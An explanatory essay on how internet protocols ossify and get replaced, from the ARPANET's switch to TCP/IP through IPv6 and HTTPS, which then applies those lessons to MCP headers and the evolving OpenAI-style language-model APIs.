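Regular use of a protocol keeps only the parts that people actually vary open to change. In 1981, the designers of the Internet Protocol reserved a block of addresses for future use without saying what it was for. Engineers later gave half of the block a purpose, but the other half, about 268 million addresses, remains unusable even though addresses of this kind have run short. In TLS, the extension a browser uses to name the site it wants has room for several types of name. Only one type has ever existed, and engineers have given up on adding another, although the extension itself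 works every day.

A rule that has gone unused for years sometimes still works when it is needed. The first version of SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, has a simple rule that a device should discard any message with the wrong version number. When newer versions appeared years later, the old devices did that. Thomson and Pauly think the newer versions probably succeeded because the rule was clear. The TLS rule was also fairly simple, but it required servers to continue the connection, which gives programmers more chances to make mistakes than discarding a message does.

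Engineers can sometimes make a protocol easier to change again, as they did with an extension mechanism for the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Some DNS servers mishandled the extension, but the programs that queried them worked around the problem by retrying without it, so the faults remained. In 2019 the main DNS software makers and operators removed this workaround on an agreed date. Thomson and Pauly describe the coordination as enormous, and a small number of servers and the names they served became unreachable for most clients. The mechanism was already in wide use by then, so most of the internet was ready for the change.

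### Whether to accept malformed messages

Software might avoid the harm of rejecting valid messages by accepting as much as it can. Internet engineers long followed roughly this advice, known as the robustness principle. A 1980 specification edited by Jon Postel said that programs should be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept, because people might read the specification differently.

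Thomson and Schinazi (2023), in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, argue that accepting faulty messages makes a protocol harder to change. If most programs tolerate a mistake, new programs can make it without anyone noticing, and later programs have to tolerate it to work with them. They give an example from TLS, where some widely used servers closed the connection if the browser's first message ended with an empty extension, even though the protocol allowed it. Browser makers learned to put something else last, and the servers' bug became, in effect, a rule that every new browser had to follow.

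Thomson and Schinazi recommend what they call "virtuous intolerance", which means stopping with a clear error when a message breaks the rules or the rules do not cover it. A programmer who gets such an error while writing new software will fix the mistake the same day. For this to work, enough existing software must be strict that new programs run into these errors early. They credit an HTTP/2 error code with improving the security of sites in use, because it allowed connections with inadequate encryption to be rejected.

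Other engineers disagreed with earlier drafts, one of which had the file name "postel-was-wrong". A later draft was titled *The Harmful Consequences of the Robustness Principle* (Thomson, 2018). In a debate about the principle, Deborah Brungard of AT&T defended it for routing, where operators cannot replace all their equipment at once. Barry Leiba replied that tolerance had flooded email with badly formed messages. In the same debate, *deprecating Postel's principle- considered harmful* (Kumari, 2019) argued for applying the principle with judgement, and warned that protocols ossify if everyone ignores it, because every bit then needs a definition and a check.

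Much of this argument comes from treating two kinds of message alike. Rejecting messages that are new but allowed, such as one with an unknown extension, causes ossification, while accepting forbidden messages lets mistakes accumulate. Thomson and Schinazi agree that a good extension mechanism specifies how software should handle unknown additions, so the strictness they recommend need not block new features.

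The main disagreement is over cases the specification doesn't cover. A reply in *I-D Action* (2017) by Petr Špaček, who develops DNS software, gives both positions. Joe Touch held that a receiver should allow any value in bits that have no use yet. Špaček wanted programs to reject whatever the specification does not explicitly allow, because DNS had become "a mess" of servers that accept different things. Designers can avoid the dispute by specifying from the start how software should handle unknown input.

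Strictness also depends on somebody being able to repair the software it shuts out. Thomson and Schinazi limit their advice to software that its makers can update in good time. The advice suits an SDK that developers update every month, but not a printer that nobody has updated in ten years. They also note that the Internet Architecture Board's approval of their document was broad but not unanimous.

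### Depending on what nobody promised

Hyrum's law is broader than ossification, which is about the parts of a protocol that the rules allow to vary. According to Nordic APIs' *What Does Hyrum’s Law Mean for API Design?*, the Google engineer Hyrum Wright observed that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviors, whatever its documentation promises.

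For example, suppose the weather server from the first section always lists its tools in alphabetical order because of how its programmer stored them. A developer writes an app that always calls the third tool on the list. If the programmer adds a tool called "get_air_quality", the app may start calling the wrong one, although the programmer never promised to keep the order. The programmer could ask ten users whether they rely on the order, but with a million users it is safer to assume that somebody does.

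The remedies for ossification help here too, up to a point. The programmer could shuffle the list each time so that nobody can depend on its order, much as GREASE varies what browsers send. Under the July 2026 revision of MCP, however, servers should return their tools in a consistent order, so that clients can store the list and models can process repeated requests with less computation, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog. Once servers do this, some clients will probably depend on the order for other reasons.

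### Do MCP's new headers invite ossification?

The same revision changes what a gateway can see. An MCP request travels over HTTP as a set of headers followed by a body. Previously a gateway that wanted to know which tool a client was calling had to open the body and search it. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project's announcement of the revision says that requests must now put the method and the tool's name in headers as well. For the hiking app's forecast, the two headers look like this:

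```
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: get_forecast
```

Another header gives the date of the revision the client is using. A gateway can use these headers to direct the request or to limit how often a client calls a tool. It could also block a dangerous tool. Servers must reject a request if its headers and body disagree, which stops a client from naming a harmless tool to the gateway and a harmful one to the server. A tool's author can also have clients copy some of the tool's inputs into headers.

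The history of TLS suggests that MCP may ossify too, though this is an inference and the announcement does not mention ossification. QUIC hides control data so that devices on the route cannot depend on it, while MCP now puts some of its control data where gateways can easily use it. A company worried about security might set its gateway to pass only the methods on an approved list. The gateway would then block any method added in a later revision, as middleboxes blocked TLS 1.3. The July revision added a method, "server/discover", that a gateway with last year's list would refuse.

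The two new headers are not equally risky. Tool names vary so much that a gateway that handled only familiar ones would fail immediately. Methods are few and change slowly, which Thomson and Pauly identify as a danger even where a field has several valid values. The version header is the closest match to TLS, because a gateway that accepts only the dates it knows would block every future revision. MCP's optional extensions may help by adding methods between revisions, so that gateways regularly encounter new ones.

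MCP is in a better position than TLS for several reasons. Gateways could already read the body, so the headers give them less reason to depend on the rest of the message. HTTP connections between companies are normally encrypted, headers included, so only a gateway that one of the parties has allowed into the connection can read them. Whoever runs such a gateway usually knows it is there and can update it. By contrast, many of the middleboxes that blocked TLS 1.3 belonged to office and mobile networks, and the websites they cut off had no control over them.

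A company may want its gateway to block unknown methods, because letting through a method nobody has checked could expose its files. A safety check can therefore cause ossification even when it works as intended. Thomson and Pauly leave deliberate blocking out of their analysis, and they mention firewalls as a common case. A company can reduce the harm by having the gateway return a clear error that names the blocked method, so that somebody can review it and update the list of allowed methods. Many TLS middleboxes instead dropped the connection, and engineers needed months of measurements to find out why.

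### An error code that changed

The July revision also changes the error code that a server returns when a client asks for a resource, such as a file, that does not exist. The code was -32002, which is specific to MCP, and is now -32602, which the underlying message format, JSON-RPC, uses for invalid parameters. The announcement warns developers to update any client that checks for -32002.

This resembles Hyrum's law but is simpler, because the old error code was part of the protocol and clients that checked for it were relying on documented behaviour. A client that isn't updated will no longer recognise a missing file. It may report an unknown error or treat the request as faulty, since the new code also covers other mistakes in a request's parameters. This probably does little harm in most programs, but it would matter in one that creates a file whenever it learns that none exists.

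The changelog has a better example of software in use shaping the rules. MCP's maintainers have divided a range of error codes between the specification and individual implementations. Implementations can use -32000 to -32019, where existing SDKs may keep the meanings they have already assigned, and the specification takes -32020 to -32099. The maintainers therefore had to renumber three errors from drafts of the revision, including the one for headers that don't match the body, which moved from -32001 to -32020. They did this before the final version came out, when few programs could have depended on the draft numbers.

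## How internet protocols were replaced or secured after wide adoption

MCP's maintainers could change an error code by publishing a new revision and warning developers. When old software can't read the new messages at all, engineers have to move everyone from one protocol to another while the network keeps running. Thaler (2017), in *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions*, distinguishes a "flag day", on which everybody switches at once, from coexistence, in which the new protocol runs beside the old one until people retire the old one. A flag day avoids the need to maintain two protocols, but it is impractical when many organisations have to take part. Coexistence lets each organisation choose when to switch, but the longer it lasts, the more equipment people may install that depends on the old protocol.

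### The day the ARPANET switched off NCP

The best-known flag day took place on the ARPANET, a research network funded by the US Defense Department that grew into the internet. Its computers, called hosts, exchanged data through the Network Control Program (NCP). NCP's designers had assumed a single uniform network, so the protocol could not handle the radio and satellite networks that the department began to build in the 1970s. NCP addresses also had only 8 bits, enough for 256 hosts, according to the Internet Society's *Final report on TCP/IP migration in 1983* (2016). NCP's replacement, TCP/IP, could connect different kinds of networks, and its 32-bit addresses allowed for about 4 billion hosts.

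*NCP/TCP Transition Plan* (Postel, 1981) gave every organisation on the network until January 1982 to start converting its hosts from NCP to TCP and until November to finish. NCP would go out of service on 1 January 1983. Until then, some hosts would run only NCP and others only TCP, so a few hosts that ran both would serve as relays. To get a file from a host that used the other protocol, a user would log in to a relay, copy the file there with one protocol, and then fetch it with the other.

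Postel worried that the relays would be overloaded. As a rough measure of the load, he multiplied the number of hosts that had only NCP by the number that had only TCP:

| Date | Hosts with both | NCP only | TCP only | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1982 | 20 | 178 | 2 | 356 |
| July 1982 | 95 | 90 | 40 | 3,600 |
| September 1982 | 100 | 85 | 45 | 3,825 |
| December 1982 | 155 | 20 | 70 | 1,400 |
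| 31 December 1982 | 170 | 0 | 80 | 0 |

If 100 of the first 200 hosts had run only NCP and the other 100 only TCP, the load would have been 10,000. A host that runs both protocols never needs a relay, so relays had less work when more hosts kept NCP while adding TCP. Postel called these numbers speculative.

The operators also rehearsed. *Arpanet Protocol Thread*, a collection of posts by staff at Carnegie Mellon University, includes a September 1982 notice that the university's ARPANET service would stop for four hours on Friday, 1 October. One writer had hoped the network's operators would choose a weekend.

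Malis (2020), in *Question*, a message to a mailing list on internet history, recalls writing the code that made the network's switching computers drop NCP packets, one host at a time. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, had a list of hosts that could keep using NCP. Malis spent New Year's Day 1983 in the operations centre, cutting off the others and taking calls from site managers who had ignored many warnings. He told them how to ask DARPA for an exemption, and switched the filters off and on as DARPA directed. At the University of California, Los Angeles, where the central computer had run TCP/IP for several years, the day was "pretty much a non-event", according to Braden (2013) in *the Jan 1 1983 cutover to TCP/IP on the ARPAnet*. Alex McKenzie, writing in the same discussion as Malis, put the end of the conversion at June 1983, so even a cutover set for a single day took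 about six months to complete.

The Internet Society concludes that people will change protocol if they have a strong incentive, such as the threat of disconnection, and suggests that this could work again. That seems optimistic for the whole internet. Postel expected only 250 hosts at the deadline, and one government department paid for the network and could disconnect any of them. Nobody has that power over today's internet, though a company still has it over its own servers.

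### OSI had official backing and no switch to turn off

Governments in Europe and the United States later backed the OSI protocols, but they could only endorse OSI or require its use in places they controlled. TCP/IP had free, working software. *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008) recounts that the Defense Department's research agency funded a version of TCP/IP for BSD, an operating system with openly available code, and that others then adopted it. Thaler and Aboba think free code also explains why TCP/IP beat Novell's IPX protocol, which they consider the better design at the time. In most of the cases they studied, technical quality was not a primary factor in a protocol's early success.

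By 1990 it was clear that the internet would run short of addresses, and one proposal was to replace the version of the Internet Protocol then in use, IPv4, with OSI's network protocol, which had longer addresses. In 1994 the IETF chose instead to change as little as possible, and the result was version 6 of the Internet Protocol (IPv6). According to Bucknall and colleagues, the growth of the web after 1993 made it effectively impossible to displace TCP/IP, and the American and European mandates for OSI faded. One part of OSI, the X.509 certificate format, did survive, and secure websites use it to prove their identity.

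### IPv6 and the cost of running two protocols

IPv6 has 128-bit addresses, enough to give every device its own. A host that has only IPv4 cannot communicate directly with one that has only IPv6, and by the 1990s the internet was too big for every host to switch on the same day. The plan was for every host and network to add IPv6 alongside IPv4, an arrangement called a dual stack, so that IPv4 could be turned off once everyone had both.

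*The IPv6 transition* (2024), from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, explains why IPv6 did not take off as IPv4 had, despite a "naive expectation" that it would. Application developers had no reason to support IPv6 until operating systems did, operating system makers had no reason to add it until internet providers offered it, and providers had no reason to offer it until applications used it. Early adopters also paid for two networks and got little in return, because IPv6 was no faster or more secure than IPv4 and its main benefit was preventing a future shortage of addresses.

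Makers of operating systems eventually added IPv6 first, which left computers with IPv6 scattered across networks that carried only IPv4. To connect them, engineers put IPv6 packets inside IPv4 packets, a technique called tunnelling. Firewalls blocked the packets of one tunnelling system, 6to4, because they did not recognise them, much as middleboxes later blocked TLS 1.3. Between 20% and 30% of 6to4 connections failed, as did about 40% of connections over its successor, Teredo. These failures damaged IPv6's reputation.

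### How address sharing weakened the incentive to move

Meanwhile, engineers had developed network address translation (NAT), which conserves IPv4 addresses by letting many devices share one public address. Suppose a phone and a laptop in the same house both open the same website. The home router has given each a private address that is not valid outside the house. When the phone sends its request, the router replaces the private address with the household's public one, adds a port number, say 40001, and records that this number stands for the phone. The laptop gets 40002. The website sends both replies to the same public address, and the router uses the port numbers to pass each reply to the right device. There are 65,536 port numbers, and the router can reuse one after a connection ends.

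Huston (2026), in *IP Addresses Through 2025*, estimates that more than 30 billion devices now share about 3 billion advertised IPv4 addresses. Network address translation (NAT) lets devices share an address, but a program outside a home network can't start a connection to a phone inside it, because the router has no record of where to send the traffic. Huston observes that services that could not work behind NAT have dropped out of use on the public internet. Most people only connect to servers, so few notice this limitation.

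NAT spread more easily than IPv6 because anyone could install it without asking anyone else, and whoever paid for it got the benefit. Thaler and Aboba list these as the two conditions under which a protocol spreads most easily, and NAT is their standard example. In the terms of the worked example, NAT raised the value of the old interface without requiring any other developer to move. The Internet Architecture Board had recommended treating such workarounds as short-term fixes and planning how to phase them out, but Thaler notes that they continued to reduce the incentive to deploy IPv6.

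The price of an IPv4 address shows how far the pressure has eased. Huston puts it at just under $10 before 2016 and between $45 and $60 at the end of 2021. The average fell by about half during 2025, to around $22, and one large block sold for $9 an address. IPv6 adoption is part of the reason. Most applications use IPv6 when it is available, so a network that adds it needs fewer IPv4 addresses. This lowers the price for other networks and makes it a little cheaper for them to stay with IPv4.

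Jacobs reports in *IPv6 traffic reaches parity with IPv4 for the first time* that Amazon has charged its cloud customers $0.005 an hour to rent each IPv4 address since 2024. That is about $44 a year, twice the average price of buying an address.

### What moved IPv6, and how far

South Korea and Japan offered tax incentives for IPv6, and Belgium and Singapore required private companies to support it. Thaler finds that few of these measures gave enough benefit to drive significant deployment, and sees little sign that lower address registry fees had much effect.

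Coordinating the switch to IPv6 worked better. If a large website enabled IPv6 before its competitors did, visitors with faulty IPv6 connections might leave for a competitor. On World IPv6 Day, competitors enabled it together, agreeing to turn it off at the end of the day. Some found no problems and left it on. A second event, World IPv6 Launch, asked websites to enable IPv6 permanently and large internet providers to enable it for at least 1% of their users. Thaler attributes much of the success to the Internet Society, which was independent of the competing companies and brought them together.

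Fourth-generation mobile networks also helped IPv6 spread. They could run it alongside IPv4 at no extra cost, whereas running both was impractical on third-generation networks. The central pool of unused IPv4 addresses had run out in 2011, so operators that were still growing had a reason to adopt IPv6. APNIC measured IPv6 deployment rising from 0.5% in 2012 to 17.4% at the start of 2018.

Google first recorded half of its users on IPv6 on 28 March 2026, at 50.1%, and Jacobs reports that the share then moved between 45% and 50%. APNIC's figure in April was 42%. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) attributes most of the gap to APNIC's weighting of each country by its number of internet users. Adoption also differs widely between countries. Brazil reached 60% on 28 October 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Brazil achieves milestone as 60% of internet users adopt IPv6*, while the share in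 the United States hardly changed between mid-2019 and late 2024.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on what IPv6 was for. APNIC's 2024 article extended the trend since 2020 and got a completion date of late 2045. It also questioned the need to restore a unique address for every device if the internet can work for 30 years without one. The 2026 article rejects talk of systemic failure. It argues that established operators sensibly wanted a return on the IPv4 networks they had paid for, while newer ones, such as the Indian mobile network Reliance Jio, often found it cheaper to build on IPv6. Both accounts seem right about the incentives. But as Thaler writes, adopting two technologies "is not the same as transitioning from one technology to another". Most networks with IPv6 still run IPv4 or translate to it, so neither 42% nor 50% measures how much of IPv4 has been replaced.

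A partial move to IPv6 is still useful, because networks that have adopted it need fewer IPv4 addresses. But if clients and servers still support an old security protocol, an attacker may be able to force them back to it, as the POODLE attack did with SSL 3.0, which can cancel the benefit of the newer protocol.

### Why security came late

The internet's early users were a small community of academics who mostly trusted one another. In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine and disabled more than 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those connected. Bucknall and colleagues recount that Steve Bellovin described serious security flaws in TCP/IP around the same time. The protocols did not check where a packet really came from, so an attacker could pose as a trusted machine and run commands on another.

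Thaler and Aboba explain that security flaws do not stop a protocol early on because attackers often take an interest only after it has spread widely enough to make a good target. By then it is hard to change, because so many people have to take part. They add that a flawed protocol can still thrive if its designers left room to fix it. WEP, the first encryption scheme for Wi-Fi, used its cipher badly and could not be extended, but the wider Wi-Fi standard was flexible enough to take a replacement. Some early online games had weak protection against cheating and no easy way to add more, and they failed after a good start.

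Bucknall and colleagues divide the obstacles to adding security late into practical and economic ones. Practical obstacles include the price of new software, slower connections, and the difficulty of changing a running system without interrupting it. Economic obstacles are the incentive problems described earlier, which can stop people from adopting a secure protocol even when it is affordable and ready to use. The two can overlap, since a small practical obstacle is enough to deter someone who expects no benefit.

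### HTTPS, an upgrade that sites could ignore

HTTP became a published standard in 1996 without encryption, so anyone on the route between a browser and a website could read or alter the pages. The browser company Netscape was already developing a fix, which the IETF took over and published as TLS in 1999. HTTPS, which is HTTP carried inside TLS, followed in 2000.

Each website could adopt HTTPS when it liked, without a flag day or a second network. A site can answer at both "http" and "https" addresses and redirect visitors to the secure one, and old browsers continue to work. But sites could also choose not to upgrade. For years the main users were sites that handled payments, because the payment card industry required HTTPS. In 2017, 17 years after the standard came out, half of the most popular websites still used HTTP by default and most smaller ones did not support HTTPS at all.

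The technology to encrypt web pages in transit had been ready since the late 1990s, but a site needed a certificate, which cost money and was difficult to install even for specialists. Sites also had little economic incentive to encrypt, because sending pages unencrypted put their visitors at risk and did the sites themselves little direct harm.

Bucknall and colleagues credit three changes with making HTTPS widespread. Let's Encrypt issued free certificates through an automated process, so owners of even small sites could get one without paying or filling in forms. Browsers began to warn people when a connection was not secure, which gave site owners a reason to adopt HTTPS, since a warning can drive visitors away. And the US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016.

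In the terms of the worked example, Let's Encrypt cut the switching cost and the browser warnings added a penalty for staying on HTTP. A few companies make nearly all browsers, so their decisions to show warnings changed the incentives of millions of site owners. The federal mandate covered only a small part of the web, though it may have helped make HTTPS look normal. All three came within a few years of one another, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

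The IETF also used a new version of HTTP, HTTP/2, to tighten security by making the rules for TLS much stricter. HTTP/2 banned a long list of weak ciphers, as well as renegotiation, a feature that let the two sides change the terms of a connection after it had started. Most of the resulting problems were minor and short-lived, but some sites had relied on renegotiation to check who their users were, and engineers had to design a substitute. The working group also considered dropping the unencrypted form of HTTP/2, but decided that this would put adoption at too much risk. Thaler notes that hardly anyone ended up using the unencrypted form.

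### Signed names and signed routes

The original Domain Name System (DNS) offers no proof that the address it gives for a website is genuine, so an attacker who can forge an answer can send people to the wrong machine. DNSSEC, introduced in 2005, lets the owner of a domain name sign the answers so that anyone looking up the name can check them. More than 20 years later, its adoption is still below 10%.

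Bucknall and colleagues attribute the low adoption of DNSSEC partly to a collective action problem. Signing a name protects nobody unless the programs that look it up check the signature, and checking is of little use while few names are signed. The 2024 APNIC article argues instead that DNSSEC is too complex, fragile and slow for most services, and that TLS already does the important part of the job, because a browser sent to the wrong address will find that the machine there lacks the right certificate. If so, many site owners who ignore DNSSEC are making a reasonable choice, and low adoption is weaker evidence of a collective action problem than it seems. The argument about TLS is less convincing for email, where servers often accept a connection without checking a certificate.

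Routing has a similar weakness. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to tell one another which addresses they can reach. A network can announce addresses that belong to somebody else, by mistake or on purpose, and traffic meant for those addresses may go to the wrong place. The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) lets the holder of a block of addresses publish a signed statement of which network may announce it. Other networks can reject announcements that contradict the statement.

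RPKI has only recently reached 50% coverage, and Bucknall and colleagues attribute the delay to organisational difficulties like those that slowed DNSSEC. Coverage is the share of routes that have a signed statement, and it overstates the protection because a statement only helps where other networks check it. An APNIC article expresses doubt that RPKI is of much use now that large companies deliver most content over very short routes, from servers close to the user. Still, the operators responsible for half of all routes evidently considered it worth adopting.

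### Changes that spread faster

Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN) lets a router signal that it is getting busy by marking packets instead of discarding them. The IETF standardised it in 2001. In the first attempts to use it, some home routers crashed when they received the new marks, and firewalls removed the marks or dropped the packets. In the late 2000s, Linux and Windows servers began to accept ECN whenever a client asked for it, but never asked for it themselves. This carried almost no risk, since problems could arise only for clients deliberately set to ask. According to Thaler, the share of the million most popular web servers that supported ECN rose from near zero in 2008 to 11% in 2011, 30% in 2012 and 65% in late 2014.

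Website owners did not have to turn on ECN support themselves, because software they already used began enabling it by default. But ECN improves a connection only if the client asks for it and the routers along the way mark packets, and in 2017 neither was yet happening on a large scale.

The move to encryption that resists quantum computers was faster. A large quantum computer could break the methods browsers and servers usually use to agree on a secret key, and an attacker can record traffic today and decrypt it once such a machine exists. Engineers therefore added a resistant method alongside the old one. Chrome turned it on by default for desktop users in April 2024. By late October 2025, according to Cloudflare, more than half of the human web traffic to its network had this protection.

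Post-quantum key exchange in TLS avoided several of the obstacles that had slowed HTTPS and DNSSEC. Site owners had nothing to buy or install once their provider had updated its servers. A few browser makers and large providers control both ends of many connections, so they could deploy the change with little outside help. TLS 1.3 also already let browsers and servers choose between key exchange methods, so a browser could offer both the old and the new, and an older server could pick the one it knew. The change still ran into ossification, because the new keys made the browser's opening message too large for a single packet, and some servers failed because they had only ever received it in one piece. Certificates also need quantum-resistant signatures, and replacing the current ones is a separate, slower job.

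### Planning the replacement in advance

Thaler recommends that a transition plan start with what people have installed, which often differs from the specification, and then work out what each party stands to gain or lose. He warns that this second step is prone to wishful thinking. Some early advocates of IPv6 exaggerated its security and predicted that IPv4 addresses would run out years sooner than they did, and some people concluded that the protocol itself lacked credibility.

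A plan also needs a rule for when to remove the old protocol. The rule can set a date, as when US regulators ended analogue television broadcasts on 12 June 2009, or a level of use below which the old protocol is removed. Thaler considers dates impossible to impose on uncoordinated transitions at the scale of the internet, and generally prefers criteria such as level of use. He also asks for a fallback, such as the plan to switch IPv6 off again at the end of World IPv6 Day.

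Incompatible changes to a standard are easier to make early. In 2003 the IETF set rules for domain names in scripts such as Arabic or Chinese. Its 2008 revision treated a couple of characters differently, so some existing names could stop working or lead to a different site. The IETF accepted this because few such names were in use at the time. Even so, a couple of browser makers feared that users would blame the browser if a familiar link sent them to a fraudulent site, and some applications kept converting names the old way.

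The designers of HTTP/2 went further and planned for their protocol's replacement. They left out most of the usual extension points unless they saw an immediate need for one, because they expected replacing the whole protocol to be easier than keeping unused options working. Replacement required a reliable way for browser and server to agree on a version, so they added one to TLS and used it to deploy several draft versions while they were still writing the standard. Choosing between versions never caused a problem in those trials. The version mechanism was in regular use before the protocol was finished, which fits Thomson and Pauly's reasoning.

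## How the common API for language models has changed

The designers of HTTP/2 planned for its replacement before finishing it, but nobody did that for Chat Completions, the format the hiking app used to ask about Mount Kenya. OpenAI released Chat Completions in March 2023 and has since offered two richer interfaces. It shut down the first, the Assistants API, in August 2026, while Chat Completions is still running.

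### Why rivals copied OpenAI

When rival models appeared, many developers had already written programs for OpenAI's. Modular, which makes software for running AI models, points out that people had built tools, frameworks and SDKs around OpenAI's format, so trying another supplier could mean tedious rewriting. If the new supplier accepts the same format, developers avoid most of that work. They change the server address, access key and model name, and can often leave the rest of the program alone.

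Makers of open-source software for running models had the same reason to copy the format, since people could then use their existing apps with a model on their own computer. A library for web developers can now connect to all of these suppliers with one generic connector. TanStack's *OpenAI-Compatible Adapter* lists DeepSeek, Moonshot, Perplexity and NVIDIA, along with local programs such as LM Studio.

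Thought Eddies' *OpenAI Compatible API Implementation Variance* found no canonical definition of OpenAI's API format for rivals to follow, only suppliers that returned replies of the same shape but often behaved differently. In practice, the definition is whatever OpenAI's servers accept, and OpenAI can change that without asking anyone.

### Where compatibility ends

The question about Mount Kenya works almost everywhere because it only requires sending and receiving text. The interfaces differ in features that suppliers added later, each in its own way.

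Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's format had no field for this text, so suppliers that wanted to return it added their own fields, under different names. *Standardized Reasoning Content*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, compares several of them. vLLM and xAI call the field "reasoning_content", Ollama calls it "thinking" and Groq calls it "reasoning". An app that shows users the reasoning from all four has to check three different fields.

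Even an optional field can cause trouble, which is ossification on a small scale. Thought Eddies' *Datadog and the OpenAI API Spec* describes a library from the monitoring company Datadog that began adding a setting to every streamed request to record how much text the model had processed. OpenAI's servers accept the setting, but one "compatible" supplier could not handle it, so the developer had to write a separate client for that supplier.

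Suppliers also differ in how they cache, or store for reuse, the repeated opening of a prompt. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, developers can keep a cached prompt for 12 hours if they pay 2.5 times the normal input price to store it. Anthropic sells storage for five minutes or one hour. For its model Claude Opus 5.5, these cost $5 and $8 per million tokens (word fragments), compared with $4 for ordinary input. A developer who changes supplier may therefore pay a very different amount for the same answers.

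Tool calls vary more. Some apps force the model to call a tool, often because a tool call has fixed fields that a program can read. Opus 5.5 rejects requests that force a tool call, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. Anthropic directs developers who need a fixed layout to a separate feature called structured outputs.

Suppliers can also drop common fields. "Temperature", which controls how random a model's choice of words is, was one of the most familiar settings for years. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, does not accept custom values for it. Seven weeks later, Anthropic removed the field from the newest version of its API.

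### The short life of the Assistants API

Chat Completions requires the app to store the conversation and resend it with each request. OpenAI launched the Assistants API in November 2023 to do more of this work on its own servers. A developer created an "assistant", which combined a model, instructions and tools. The app added the user's messages to a "thread" and started a "run", in which the assistant processed the thread. The app then had to keep checking whether the run had finished.

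In its shutdown notice, OpenAI (2025) called the Assistants API "our early take on how agents could be built", from before it had reasoning models. It had first planned to close the API in the first half of 2026, according to a statement reproduced in the forum thread *Are they deprecating the Assistants API?*. In August 2025 it announced that the API was deprecated, meaning it still worked but was due to be removed, and gave developers a year's notice. According to OpenAI's email in *Deprecation Notice* (2025), the API would get no new features or models during that year.

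OpenAI closed the Assistants API on 26 August 2026. Microsoft retired its own version on Azure the same day and directed customers to its Foundry Agents service, according to Collab365's *Azure OpenAI retires Assistants API next week* (2026). The shutdown resembled the end of NCP on the ARPANET, because OpenAI and Microsoft ran the servers and could turn them off.

Developers who left the Assistants API early and followed OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* had to move twice. In the guide, OpenAI told them to replace each assistant with a "prompt", another kind of object stored on its servers. On 3 June 2026, before Assistants had closed, OpenAI announced that it would remove prompts too, and it now advises developers to put that material in their own code. Once the Assistants API closed, developers could no longer retrieve threads (stored conversations) from it, and could carry over only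 the messages they had saved themselves.

### Responses and Open Responses

OpenAI's current interface is the Responses API, introduced in 2025. The hiking app's question looks much as it did before:

```
POST /v1/responses
{
  "model": "example-model",
  "input": [
    {"role": "user", "content": "How high is Mount Kenya?"}
  ]
}
```

The reply has changed more than the request. Chat Completions returns a message, while Responses returns a list of items, each labelled with its type, such as a message or a tool call. With Responses, the app can resend the conversation each time or let OpenAI store it. OpenAI also moved the parts of Assistants that it wanted to keep into Responses, and added support for MCP and built-in tools such as web search.

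OpenAI still runs Chat Completions alongside Responses. It released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on both interfaces in September 2026, and did the same with GPT-6.1 Terra in October. But it offers many new features only through Responses, such as letting an agent continue working while it waits for a tool. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol still answer plain questions through Chat Completions but can call tools only through Responses. If the hiking app used Astra, it could ask how high Mount Kenya is through Chat Completions, but would need Responses to look up tomorrow's weather there.

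Astra also has a safety check that looks for misaligned behavior while an agent works and can stop a conversation for review. The check runs on supported Responses requests, so the rule on tool calls sends Astra's agents to the interface where OpenAI can monitor them, though the changelog does not give this as a reason for the rule.

OpenAI can also influence other suppliers through its own software. Its coding agent, Codex CLI, dropped Chat Completions in February 2026 and now uses only Responses, according to Daniel Vaughan's *The August 2026 Deprecation Wave* (2026). A supplier that wants its models to work in Codex CLI presumably has to support Responses or put a converter in front of its servers.

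In January 2026 OpenAI and several partners released Open Responses, a version of the format that any supplier can implement. InfoQ's *Open Responses Specification Enables Unified Agentic LLM Workflows* (2026) lists the model-sharing site Hugging Face and the web company Vercel among the supporters. *Open Responses for the Open Source Community* states that the aim is to let developers use several suppliers without translating between their formats. Open Responses' *Specification* uses words such as "MUST" and "SHOULD" with the fixed meanings they have in internet standards, so a supplier can check whether its software complies. Suppliers that copied Chat Completions had no specification of this kind to follow.

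It is hard to tell how far Open Responses has spread. Its code repository had 706 stars, which work like bookmarks, two weeks after it was created, according to Ecosyste.ms' *openresponses* (2026), but stars measure interest rather than use. In March, *Multi-Provider Inference API* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, built on OpenAI's format under a "compatibility-first" principle so that existing applications would keep working. Anyone can submit such a draft, so it does not show that the IETF supports the idea. In June, Amazon's cloud service Bedrock began offering OpenAI's models through a compatible Responses interface.

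Chat Completions is still more widely used than Responses. LLM-Rosetta's *API Standards*, the documentation for a converter, calls it the most widely adopted of the five standards the converter supports. OpenAI can get its own customers to switch by reserving features for Responses, much as a large company in the worked example could bring developers with it. It has less influence over people who use Chat Completions only to reach DeepSeek or a model running on a laptop.

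### Promised support and actual support

OpenAI had announced no shutdown date for Chat Completions by mid-November 2026. The minimum notice periods that OpenAI publishes cover models, not interfaces. They are six months for generally available models and three for specialized variants, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. Preview models may get only two weeks. Actual notice has varied:

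| Retired by OpenAI | Notice | Shutdown | Time to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants API | 26 August 2025 | 26 August 2026 | 12 months |
| Reusable prompts | 3 June 2026 | 30 November 2026 | Almost 6 months |
| GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got half the promised minimum, and OpenAI's list gives no reason.

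Anthropic makes a more explicit promise about its interface. Each API request includes a version date, and Anthropic promises to keep existing input and output fields within a version, according to its *API versions*. It may still add optional fields and change the conditions for some errors. The 1 June 2023 version was the latest until 21 October 2026. Anthropic's new SDKs use the October version by default, so developers who upgrade the SDK also upgrade the interface unless they choose otherwise.

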